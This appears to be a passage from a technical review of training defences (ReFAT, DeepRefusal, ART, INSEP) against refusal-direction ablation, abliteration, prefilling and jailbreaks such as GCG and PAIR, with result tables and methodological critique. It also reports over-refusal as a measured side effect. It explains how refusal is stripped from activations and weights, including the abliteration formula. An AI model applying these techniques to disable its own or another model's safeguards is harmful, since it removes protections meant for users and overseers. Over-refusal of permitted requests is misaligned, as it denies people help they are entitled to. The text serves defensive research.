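Subtracting the mean difference and applying the test attack have the same effect on a typical harmful request but different effects on others. In the two-dimensional example, where the mean difference is (3, 4), both operations move the harmful average (4, 5) to the harmless average (1, 1). A request at (7, 6) has position 9 along r. Subtraction moves it to (4, 2), at position 4, while the test attack moves it to (2.44, −0.08), at position 1.4.

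During training, a request that the model represents as very harmful keeps some of its signal, so the model could partly adapt by refusing at lower levels of the signal. This would not help against the test attack, which moves every request to the same position. Good results under that attack therefore show that the model's resistance extends beyond the exact disturbance used in training.

The code may not follow the printed loss. The pseudocode also subtracts the mean difference, but a remark in the conference version suggests a third operation. Yu and colleagues explain there that training leaves out the harmless average to save time, and that including it made little difference in early experiments. The remark would fit code that zeroes a request's position along the direction without adding the harmless average back. The harmful average would then land at (0.16, −0.12) instead of (1,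 1). Zeroing had hurt performance in their early experiments, perhaps because harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B do not sit near zero. They sit closer to zero in Gemma-2B, one of the models that Arditi and colleagues used, which may be why the earlier work saw little damage.

Ablating the same direction twice has no more effect than ablating it once, but subtracting a vector twice moves the activation twice as far. A shift made at layer 8 is still present at layer 9, where the formula subtracts again. Code that applied the formula literally at 25 layers would push the activations of harmful requests far past the harmless average. The paper's loss doesn't specify whether the shifts accumulate this way, so two people who reimplement ReFAT from the paper could train against quite different perturbations.

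### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with R2D2, with refusal training on the same data but without ablation, and with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which uses gradient search to perturb the token embeddings. They trained these models themselves, though R2D2 ran into memory and stability problems on Gemma. For LAT, they tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, so the LAT figures reflect different training data and settings as well as a different adversary. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench.

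| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| LAT (released model) | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
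| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
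| CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

Comparing ReFAT with refusal training best isolates the effect of removing the refusal direction. PAIR's success rates against ReFAT are about half those against refusal training or lower: 11.5% against 29.1% on Llama, 21.8% against 43.4% on Mistral, and 8.75% against 29.5% on Gemma. The differences under GCG are even larger on Mistral and Gemma. ReFAT's training included no GCG suffixes or PAIR rewrites, so the robustness it gained from a disturbance inside the network carried over to text attacks. This is good evidence that jailbreaks depend on the refusal direction, and I find it more persuasive than the cosine similarities.

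ReFAT's results are more mixed when compared with the methods that use gradient search. On Llama, ReFAT does better than LAT under PAIR (11.5% against 20.7%) and ablation (10.4% against 45.0%), but LAT does better under GCG (9.06% against 13.3%) and on direct requests. With 400 test requests, a gap of 4 or 5 points between rates of this size could be chance, so the GCG result is borderline, though the PAIR result is not. Each rate also comes from a single trained model, and a second training run might change it by more than 4 or 5 points.

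The AutoDAN and human template columns are weak tests of a defence on Llama, because both attacks succeeded less often against the original model than asking directly did, which left little room to improve. They are more informative on Mistral, where ReFAT cut the templates' success rate to 6.5% but AutoDAN still succeeded 28.5% of the time. On Gemma, ReFAT did no better than plain refusal training against the templates.

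ReFAT's largest gains are under ablation, where the other methods leave attack success rates between 36.5% and 70.0%. This is also the test most like ReFAT's own training, and the attack could have been stronger. Yu and colleagues ablated each layer's difference in means without comparing candidates, while Arditi and colleagues tested many candidates and ablated the most effective one throughout the network, as an attacker with the weights would. Later results have also been less favourable. When Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained ReFAT on eight models in *INSEP*, it scored lower on average than no defence on a combined measure of safety and usefulness.

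ReFAT hardly changed general ability. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points on Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 on Gemma, and MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.26 on a ten-point scale. Over-refusal was also low in the tests. On 100 XSTest questions held back from training, ReFAT's Llama model answered 97.6%, slightly more than the original. Mistral's answer rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but refusal training alone lowered it just as much. These results probably overstate how well the trained models avoid over-refusal, because the questions come from the same collection as the 150 used in training. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, and no ReFAT model refused more than six. This is a weak test of over-refusal because exam questions seldom look dangerous.

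Sample replies suggest what the training changed. Under ablation, the original Llama model answered a request about identity theft with "A sneaky question!" and then listed the steps. The ReFAT model also began in a jaunty tone ("The old 'don't do this' alert!") but then refused. Without ablation, both models gave a standard refusal. Ablation therefore still changes how the trained model begins its reply, but the model can still go on to refuse. This ability might also help against prefilling, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

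### Failures in other languages and in slang

Yu and colleagues also looked at GCG prompts that still jailbroke the ReFAT version of Llama. Both of the examples they print ask for help attacking web software. In one, the GCG suffix contained the word "italiano", and the model apologised in Italian and then supplied the code. In the other, the suffix mentioned "mundane Indonesian speech", and the model replied in slangy English, beginning "So, first you gotta have Apache Tomcat installed, right?"

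They note that such prompts are linguistically very different from the Alpaca instructions used to compute the refusal direction, and that the model is less sensitive to harm when it has to answer in another language or in a colloquial register. A direction measured on standard English may capture only part of what refusal depends on in other languages and registers. They suggest computing the direction from instructions that vary more in language and style.

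Yu and colleagues' explanation doesn't quite fit their own method. They used harmless prompts from Alpaca to analyze jailbreaks and run the ablation attack, but during training ReFAT computes its directions from the training data, where the harmless prompts come mainly from UltraChat. The explanation could still hold if those prompts are also mostly in standard English. But then the refusal examples probably are too, and the model may have failed because it trained on few refusals in Italian or slang, regardless of which direction the trainer removed. The two explanations have different remedies. A trainer could tell them apart by computing the direction from multilingual prompts while keeping the refusal examples the same, then making the refusal examples multilingual while computing the direction as before, and comparing success rates by language. Yu and colleagues ran neither experiment,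 and two examples cannot show how common these failures are.

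## Removing the refusal direction at random layers and tokens (DeepRefusal)

ReFAT trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction, but none of its training examples contain a reply that has already begun to comply. Xie and colleagues designed DeepRefusal to cover both cases. It ablates the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and it starts some training replies with the opening of a harmful answer, which the model must learn to break off. Unlike ReFAT, it computes the direction only once, before training.

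### Choosing one direction

Each candidate is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, at one layer and one token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Xie and colleagues then tested the candidates on separate validation prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did. A candidate passes if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones.

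A vector can pass one test and fail the other. Adding it may trigger refusals even though the model does not normally rely on it, so ablating it changes little. Or ablating it may stop refusals because it carries something else that refusal needs, such as the topic of the request, so adding it may not trigger them. DeepRefusal keeps the candidate that does best on both tests, scales it to length 1, and uses this vector r at every layer, whichever layer it came from.

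### Switching the ablation on and off

For each layer l, DeepRefusal draws a switch Qₗ that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For each token t at that layer, it draws another switch, Mₗₜ, with the same probability. The activation becomes

h′ = h − Qₗ Mₗₜ r(rᵀh)

so ablation happens only where both switches are on, which has probability p². At the recommended p = 0.5, that is a quarter of all places. The published algorithm draws separate switches for the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the module that works on each token separately.

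Ablation changes an activation in the residual stream only along r, so this example represents each activation by one number, its position along r. Suppose every token starts at 0, layer 1 adds 2, layer 2 adds 3 and layer 3 adds 1, so a token ends at 6 without ablation. Token A is the last token of a harmful request, B is part of a harmful opening, and C is the first word of the refusal.

| Layer | Layer switch | Token switches (A, B, C) | Positions before ablation | Positions after ablation |
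|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on, off, off | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| 2 | off | on, on, off | 3, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 5 |
| 3 | on | off, on, off | 4, 6, 6 | 4, 0, 6 |

Token A loses what layer 1 wrote, but the next two layers partly rebuild the signal. Token B loses its whole signal at the end. Nothing is removed at layer 2 because the layer switch is off. Token C keeps its full signal in this example. In a real network it would change too, because attention brings in information from A and B, and each layer's output depends on the altered stream it receives.

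ReFAT randomly disturbs either all of its chosen layers or none, whereas DeepRefusal almost always ablates the refusal direction at some layers and not others. In a 32-layer model at p = 0.5, the chance that a token's residual stream is never ablated is 0.75³², or about 1 in 10,000, and ablations are four layers apart on average. The model is therefore trained to refuse while the refusal signal is repeatedly removed partway through the network. After training, it runs without any ablation.

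### Harmful openings and the loss

Refusals usually begin within the first 20 tokens of a reply, and a prefilling attack starts the model past that point. Xie and colleagues therefore train the model to refuse after the first k tokens of a harmful answer, with k drawn at random between 20 and 25.

Let x be a harmful request, y its refusal, and z₁…zₖ the harmful opening. Let u be a request without such an opening and v the right reply to it, which is a helpful answer if u is harmless and a refusal if u is harmful. With H′ for the activations after random ablation, the loss is

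L = −α E[log P(y | x, z₁…zₖ; H′)] − (1 − α) E[log P(v | u; H′)]

with α = 0.2. The printed formula defines the second term only for harmless requests. The training data also include harmful requests without openings, which presumably belong in that term.

H′ appears in both terms, so DeepRefusal ablates the direction on both harmful and harmless requests, whereas ReFAT ablates it only on harmful ones. A model trained with ReFAT could therefore learn to refuse whenever it detects the ablation, whatever the request. Ablating the direction on both kinds of request removes that shortcut. Neither research group tested whether ReFAT models use it.

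The training set has 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, and 500 harmless but risky-looking questions from XSTest and OR-Bench. Training updates low-rank adapters in one pass over the data and takes about 45 minutes on a single A100 GPU. Because the direction is fixed, each update requires one forward and one backward pass, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Results on four models

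The table gives attack success rates in percent. Xie and colleagues tested with 500 harmful requests, or 100 for GCG. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task. The attacker takes the refusal direction from the released model in one ablation column and computes it afresh on the model under attack in the other. "Openings only" is refusal training with harmful openings but no ablation.

| Model and training | Human templates | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation, released model's direction | Ablation, own direction | Prefilling |
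|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.0 | 87.1 | 24.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Openings only | 4.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 7.6 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 30.1 |
| Openings only | 2.5 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 82.8 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 94.8 | not reported | 95.8 |
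| Openings only | 10.1 | 92.5 | 40.0 | 4.0 | not reported | 0.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | not reported | 0.2 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 10.6 | 89.6 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 17.5 |
| Openings only | 2.5 | 73.9 | 2.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For Mistral, the transferred direction comes from a version already trained to refuse, perhaps because the released model answers 36.7% of harmful requests without an attack.

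Most of the DeepRefusal figures are close to zero, with two large exceptions. On Llama-2, ablating the released model's direction never works, but ablating a freshly computed one works 36.9% of the time. Training made the model independent of the direction it trained against, but some of its refusal seems to have moved to a new direction that the same method can find. Brugere and colleagues object that robustness in this whole family of methods is tied to the estimate used in training, and an attacker can make another. They name DeepRefusal as an example but did not test it.

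The other exception is CodeAttack on Mistral, which still succeeds 73.5% of the time. CircuitBreaker, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers, reduced the rate to 15.4% on the same model. Xie and colleagues offer no explanation. Chen and colleagues had found that direction ablation defends poorly against CodeChameleon, another attack that hides requests in code, so the near-zero CodeAttack rates on the other three models may not carry over to similar attacks.

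DeepRefusal did less well in an independent test. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared it with their own method. They used released models where these existed and otherwise trained models with the official code. In addition to the difference-in-means direction, they ablated a direction optimised by gradient search to control refusal. Each cell gives the figure for the original model and then for DeepRefusal.

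| Model | Success, difference in means ablated (%) | Success, optimised direction ablated (%) | Success under PAIR (%) | XSTest questions answered (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5 → 1.0 | 63.5 → 2.5 | 11.0 → 5.5 | 72 → 60 | 6.0 → 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.0 → 16.0 | 93.0 → 37.5 | 18.5 → 5.5 | 98 → 70 | 6.4 → 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.0 → 0.0 | 93.0 → 22.0 | 31.0 → 13.0 | 98 → 34 | 6.8 → 6.3 |
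| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0 → 9.0 | 44.0 → 6.5 | 32.0 → 26.0 | 100 → 62 | 6.8 → 5.9 |

DeepRefusal does protect against ablation, but unevenly across models. Llama-3 resists it better than the other Llama model in the original results, but worse here. A different training run, choice of direction or judge could each explain the reversal (Xie and colleagues do not name the judge behind their success rates). PAIR, which was not among the original tests, still succeeds about a quarter of the time on Gemma-2-9B.

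### What each ingredient contributes

Xie and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B with direction ablation alone, harmful openings alone, both, and neither, which separates the effects of the two. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation, own direction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain refusal training) | 58.8 | 62.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
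| Harmful openings only | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| Direction ablation only | 5.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| Both | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Ablating the refusal direction during training provides almost all of the model's resistance to ablation attacks and most of its resistance to CodeAttack. Resistance to prefilling comes almost entirely from training on compliant openings. Learning to recover from ablation evidently does not teach a model to recover from a compliant opening that someone else has written, which is relevant to the ReFAT replies that began in a jaunty tone and then refused.

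Either ingredient alone leaves GCG's success rate at 50%, while the two together reduce it to 2%. A likely reason is that a GCG suffix can succeed in two ways. The search tunes it to produce a compliant opening, and successful suffixes also weaken the refusal direction. A model trained only on compliant openings still needs that direction to recover, while a model trained only under ablation cannot recover once it has started to comply. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

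It also may not apply to every training set. Plain refusal training raised GCG's success rate from 24.0% to 62.0% here, but it made almost no difference in the ReFAT experiments and reduced the rate to 3.9% in those of Sheshadri and colleagues. ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate to 13.3% on the same model without using harmful openings. The openings may be making up for a weakness that this refusal training introduced.

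The GCG results hold up across random seeds for the attack. Over three seeds, the average was 3.0% for DeepRefusal, 2.0% for LAT and 1.0% for CircuitBreaker, so these results don't favor any of the three methods. The spreads printed beside the averages are puzzling because the paper calls them standard deviations, but LAT's is 4.0, and three rates that average 2.0% cannot have a standard deviation above 3.5.

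### The price of more ablation

Raising p makes the model more robust but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal on 200 prompts, half from XSTest and half from OR-Bench. All versions in the table are Llama-3-8B with harmful openings, and all figures except p² are percentages.

| p | Share of places ablated (p²) | GCG | Ablation, released model's direction | Ablation, own direction | Over-refusal |
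|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 34.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.3 removes most of the model's dependence on the original refusal direction, but the model remains almost as vulnerable to removal of a newly estimated direction. Llama-2 shows the same pattern, in which refusal has moved to a different direction instead of becoming independent of any single one. Somewhere between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, removing the newly estimated direction also stops working as an attack. Llama-2 may need a higher p than Llama-3, but the sweep covers only one model.

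Raising p above 0.5 adds little robustness, and over-refusal rises to almost half of the harmless prompts. At p = 1 the model trains entirely without the refusal direction, so it must recognise harmful requests by other features. Alarming words are an obvious candidate, and the test prompts contain many of them. With 200 prompts, chance could explain much of the rise in over-refusal from 20.0% to 28.5%, but the rise to 49.5% is far too large to explain that way.

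The comparison with p = 0 understates the full increase in over-refusal, because that version has already been through refusal training. Xie and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for the original models, but in tests by Coalson and Hong, the original Llama-3 answered 98% of the XSTest questions and the DeepRefusal version answered 70%. On Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 98% to 34%. Those tests used only 50 questions and detected refusals by keyword, but the drops are large enough to take seriously. The drop was much smaller on ordinary requests, with the Gemma model answering 90.1% of 1,000 Alpaca instructions after DeepRefusal, compared with 97.5% before.

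DeepRefusal also reduced conversation quality. In the original experiments, Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, and the other three models lost between 0.38 and 0.90. Training with openings alone, without ablation, gave 6.28 on Llama-3 and slightly lower scores than DeepRefusal on the other three models. Most of the loss therefore comes from the fine-tuning itself, perhaps from the quality of the replies in the training data. MMLU scores hardly changed. Llama-3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4 to 72.4, about as much as with openings alone.

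Some figures in the paper are inconsistent. At p = 0.5, ablation with the model's own direction succeeds 3.3% of the time in the sweep but 0.2% in the main results, and over-refusal is 28.5% in one place and 29.0% in another. Two training runs could easily differ this much, but the paper doesn't say there were two. More seriously, the paper reports the same CircuitBreaker scores for Llama-3 and Mistral (58.82 on MMLU and 42.84 on GSM8K). These are close to the original Mistral's scores and far below the original Llama-3's, so someone probably copied the Mistral results into the Llama-3 row. The claim that CircuitBreaker severely damages Llama-3's mathematics depends on that row.

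### Fixed or recomputed directions

ReFAT keeps recomputing its directions during training. Xie and colleagues tried this in DeepRefusal, but the resulting directions were unstable and often failed the two tests. They also tried a separate direction for each layer. On Llama-3-8B, both variants did far worse under ablation. All columns except MT-Bench are attack success rates in percent.

| Directions removed in training | Ablation, own direction | GCG | Prefilling | MT-Bench |
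|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.94 |
| One per layer | 77.4 | 68.0 | 0.4 | 6.07 |
| Recomputed during training | 75.8 | 14.0 | 76.2 | 5.09 |

With recomputed directions, the model is about as vulnerable to ablation as it is without ablation training (77.7%). However, Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% on the same base model for ReFAT, which also recomputes its directions.

Part of the gap is due to differences between the attacks. The attack Yu and colleagues used breaks the original Llama-3 only 53.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the attack in the DeepRefusal tests. It also resembles ReFAT's training, so a model could withstand it and still fail when an attacker removes the most effective direction everywhere. Brugere and colleagues also found ReFAT weak against a stronger attack when they retrained it on Qwen2.5-7B. An attack that picks the most effective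 layer produced an average harm score of 0.734 out of 1 against ReFAT and 0.801 against the undefended model. However, their version may have missed something in the original code. ReFAT has no official implementation, and Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

Another possible cause is skipping the tests, since the one-per-layer variant fails just as badly and its description doesn't mention recomputing. At many layers the difference in means may have little control over refusal, so removing it leaves in place the signal that does control refusal, and the model never has to learn to refuse without that signal. Untested directions can also harm general performance. When Coalson and Hong replaced the optimised directions in their method with plain differences in means, attack success stayed low but general accuracy fell by 5.1%,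 possibly because the vectors overlapped with unrelated concepts. Similar damage could explain the recomputed variant's low MT-Bench score.

Another possibility is that the model returns to an old refusal direction once training has moved on to a new one. Coalson and Hong's method finds a new refusal direction in each of ten rounds and ablates it together with all the earlier ones. After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B produced harmful answers to 1% of requests. When training ablated only the newest direction in each round, the figure was 97%. ReFAT also removes only the current directions. If this is the problem, the remedy is to keep removing the old directions while adding new ones, rather than to use a single direction chosen at the start. This remedy is incomplete, since a newly optimised direction still jailbroke their Llama-3 model 17.0% of the time.

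The recomputed variant's attack success rate under prefilling, 76.2%, looks like that of a model trained without harmful openings. If the openings were missing, the variant's results do not isolate the effect of recomputing the direction. But their absence would not explain the variant's failure under ablation, because the version trained with a fixed direction and no openings had an attack success rate of 0.0% there. The variant also differs from ReFAT in how it removes the direction, how it treats harmless requests, the number of harmful examples and the size of the adapters. Xie and colleagues do not report how often they recomputed the direction or how many prompts they used to do so.

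All this is a good reason to test a direction before training against it, but it doesn't show that a fixed direction works better than a recomputed one. Showing that would require testing both kinds of direction in the same way, training a model against each, and comparing the models under the same attack.

### Other ways to build the direction, and other languages

Attackers can also find refusal directions without taking a difference in means, and Xie and colleagues tested three other methods on Llama-3-8B. The first uses the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that separates harmful from harmless activations. Ablating this direction succeeded 66.9% of the time on the original model and 1.3% after DeepRefusal. The other two methods come from work that treats refusal as having several dimensions. DeepRefusal reduced the success rate from 90.6% to zero for directions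 that are orthogonal to one another, and from 46.8% to zero for directions that act independently.

These results are encouraging, but the paper does not specify whether the attacker computed the three directions on the defended model or the original one, and the Llama-2 results show that this matters a great deal. Coalson and Hong measured the 37.5% on Llama-3 using a direction optimised against the defended model, with an algorithm from the same line of work as the orthogonal and independent directions. An attacker who has the weights can always optimise a direction this way, so 37.5% is the more relevant figure.

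The language tests used 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, each translated into five languages. The figures are the percentage of requests that each model answered before and after DeepRefusal.

| Model | Tamil | French | Marathi | Malayalam | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2 → 0.5 | 22.3 → 0.2 | 29.3 → 0.5 | 28.2 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.1 → 0.2 | 18.0 → 4.6 | 11.8 → 0.5 | 4.3 → 0.0 | 20.7 → 5.2 |
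| Mistral-7B | 8.9 → 3.2 | 57.3 → 4.6 | 21.4 → 5.9 | 24.6 → 5.9 | 53.2 → 4.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 16.6 → 1.1 | 18.9 → 0.7 | 24.6 → 3.9 | 12.1 → 0.9 | 24.1 → 2.1 |

DeepRefusal added no data for these languages, so the refusals carried over from the existing training set. It is unclear whether ablation was responsible, because the comparison doesn't include a model given only refusal training. The results also don't resolve the concern raised by ReFAT's failures in Italian and in slang, because the SORRY-Bench requests are plain translations without a GCG suffix. The evaluation didn't measure over-refusal in the five languages, so a model that had become more likely to refuse any request in Tamil or Marathi would score just as well.

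## Training against permanent removal of refusal from the weights (ART and INSEP)

ReFAT and DeepRefusal ablate the refusal direction in a model's activations during training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can instead edit the weights once and share a version that rarely refuses. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit by Bahrad Sokhansanj (2025) that found more than 8,600 open-weight models with altered safety behaviour in public repositories.

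The edit, abliteration, changes the matrices whose output goes into the residual stream. If W is one of these matrices and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

W′ = (I − α r rᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix and α is the strength of the edit. Take r = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and suppose a layer is about to write (2, 1), whose position along r is 2. With α = 1 it writes (0.8, −0.6) instead, at position 0. With α = 2 it writes (−0.4, −2.2), at position −2, so the layer now pushes against refusal.

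Two methods from 2026 train models to withstand this edit. Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART) makes the edit during training and penalises the edited model for harmful answers. INSEP tries to bring the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests so close together along r that removing r has little effect. It does this without making the edit during training.

### How ART trains

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that ordinary safety training shapes the original model and puts no constraint on the abliterated one. ART adds that constraint. Let θ be the model's weights, θ̃ the weights of an abliterated copy, y⁻ a harmful answer and y⁺ an acceptable one. CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model finds a text unlikely. The two loss terms are

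L_ar = −log(CE(θ̃; y⁻) + ε)

L_ret = CE(θ; y⁺)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. L_ar makes harmful answers unlikely in the copy, and L_ret keeps acceptable answers likely in the original. Training minimises L_ar + 2L_ret as follows.

1. Every 10 steps, go through the layers one at a time. At each layer, estimate the difference in means, edit only that layer's output matrices, and measure how much likelier the harmful answers become.
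2. Keep the layer where the edit helps the attacker most, and build the copy by editing that layer.
3. Compute L_ar on the copy and L_ret on the original.
4. Update the original's weights using both gradients.

ART's adversary therefore has one possible attack per layer, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and tries them all. Because interpretability research narrows the search to this short list, the adversary needs no gradient steps of its own.

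Because of the logarithm in L_ar, each further unit of cross-entropy lowers the loss by less. Raising the cross-entropy from 4 to 8 lowers the loss by 0.69, the same amount as raising it from 1 to 2. The loss still has no lower bound, unlike the corresponding term in the original version of LAT. Only L_ret prevents training from reducing general fluency to make harmful answers ever less likely.

Kuo and colleagues first define y⁺ as a refusal of the harmful request but later use it for harmless prompts. The second meaning fits better, because they mention leaving refusal training out of ART after finding that such training increased refusals of harmless requests. If so, ART teaches the edited copy what to avoid but not what to write instead. That may explain why, when Brugere and colleagues retrained ART on Llama-3.2-1B, the model answered at least 163 of 500 harmful requests with evasive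 replies such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do". None of these replies turned into a harmful answer when the user pressed on.

Step 4 also takes a shortcut, in which ART computes the gradient of L_ar for the edited weights and applies it unchanged to the original ones. When α = 1, the exact gradient for the original weights would have no component along r at the edited layer, because the edit deletes whatever that layer writes along r. The shortcut keeps this component, which has no effect on the edited copy but changes how strongly the original model signals refusal.

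### ART alone and with other defences

Kuo and colleagues designed ART to be added to defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the weights on harmful examples. They added it to two such defences, TAR and SEAM. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues used three other fine-tuning defences, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, only as comparisons.

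The table gives attack success rates in percent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from a film-review dataset.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
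| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

With Booster, fine-tuning attacks still succeeded 71.8% of the time. ART alone gives the best protection against abliteration but none against fine-tuning. TAR with ART is the best combination overall, although TAR adds nothing to ART's protection against abliteration. Results on the smaller Gemma-3-1B follow the same pattern. Abliteration succeeded 93% of the time without a defence, 49% with ART, 55% with TAR and ART, and 64% with SEAM and ART. Combining ART with a fine-tuning defence therefore protects against more kinds of attack, but makes the model no harder to abliterate than ART alone does.

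Adding ART to TAR lowers fine-tuning success from 50.4% to 43.0%. This drop is harder to explain, because ART alone has no effect on fine-tuning success. ART runs as extra training on a model that has already been through TAR, so the longer training could be responsible. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run.

The 65% abliteration success rate partly reflects a lenient way of counting. Kuo and colleagues try every layer at three strengths, which gives 96 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and count a request as answered if any version answers it. If each version answered 1% of requests, independently of the others, the combined rate would be 62%. The versions are not independent, so the typical rate for one version could be far higher than 1%. Judging errors also accumulate, because one false alarm in 96 replies counts as a success. An attacker can make 96 attempts too,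 but has to work out which replies are useful.

The attack is weak in another respect, because each version has only one edited layer and every other layer can still write along the refusal direction. The usual form of abliteration, from Arditi and colleagues, edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Both ART's training and these tests use one-layer edits, so the results cannot show how well the protection carries over to the stronger form.

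Like ReFAT, ART removes only the currently estimated direction, so the model might return to an earlier one. Coalson and Hong report that removing all the earlier directions as well adds almost no computation, so ART could probably do the same with little extra computation.

### The effect of simulating the edit

ART might work only because it penalises harmful answers, in which case the simulated edit would be unnecessary. Kuo and colleagues do not report the direct test, which would apply the same penalty to the unedited model. SEAM is a rough substitute for that test because its loss includes the same logarithmic penalty on harmful answers, computed on the unedited model. Abliteration succeeded 98.0% of the time against SEAM, compared with 65.0% against ART. SEAM differs from ART in other ways, but the gap suggests that the simulated edit matters.

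Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, ran a cleaner experiment on a related method, which trains a model to give unreliable answers once someone has removed its refusals. He taught Qwen3-14B to print a harmless marker on certain prompts, with or without a simulated abliteration during training. Both versions had the same constraints on their normal behaviour. After training under simulated abliteration, the model printed the marker in 0.55% of replies normally and in 99.98% after a real abliteration. After ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%. Abliteration can therefore remove almost all of a behaviour learned in the model's normal state, while behaviour learned under a simulated edit can survive a real one. The experiment supports ART's approach but doesn't predict how well it will work, because a marker is much easier to learn than safe conduct across all harmful requests.

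ART also helped against prefilling, whereas DeepRefusal's ablation alone had not helped. On Gemma-3-1B, the success rate of attacks using a fixed compliant opening fell from 20% to 5%. This is probably because L_ar covers every token of a harmful answer given the tokens before it, which trains the model not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. When an attacker abliterated the Gemma model and then added the opening, 67% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 96% without ART.

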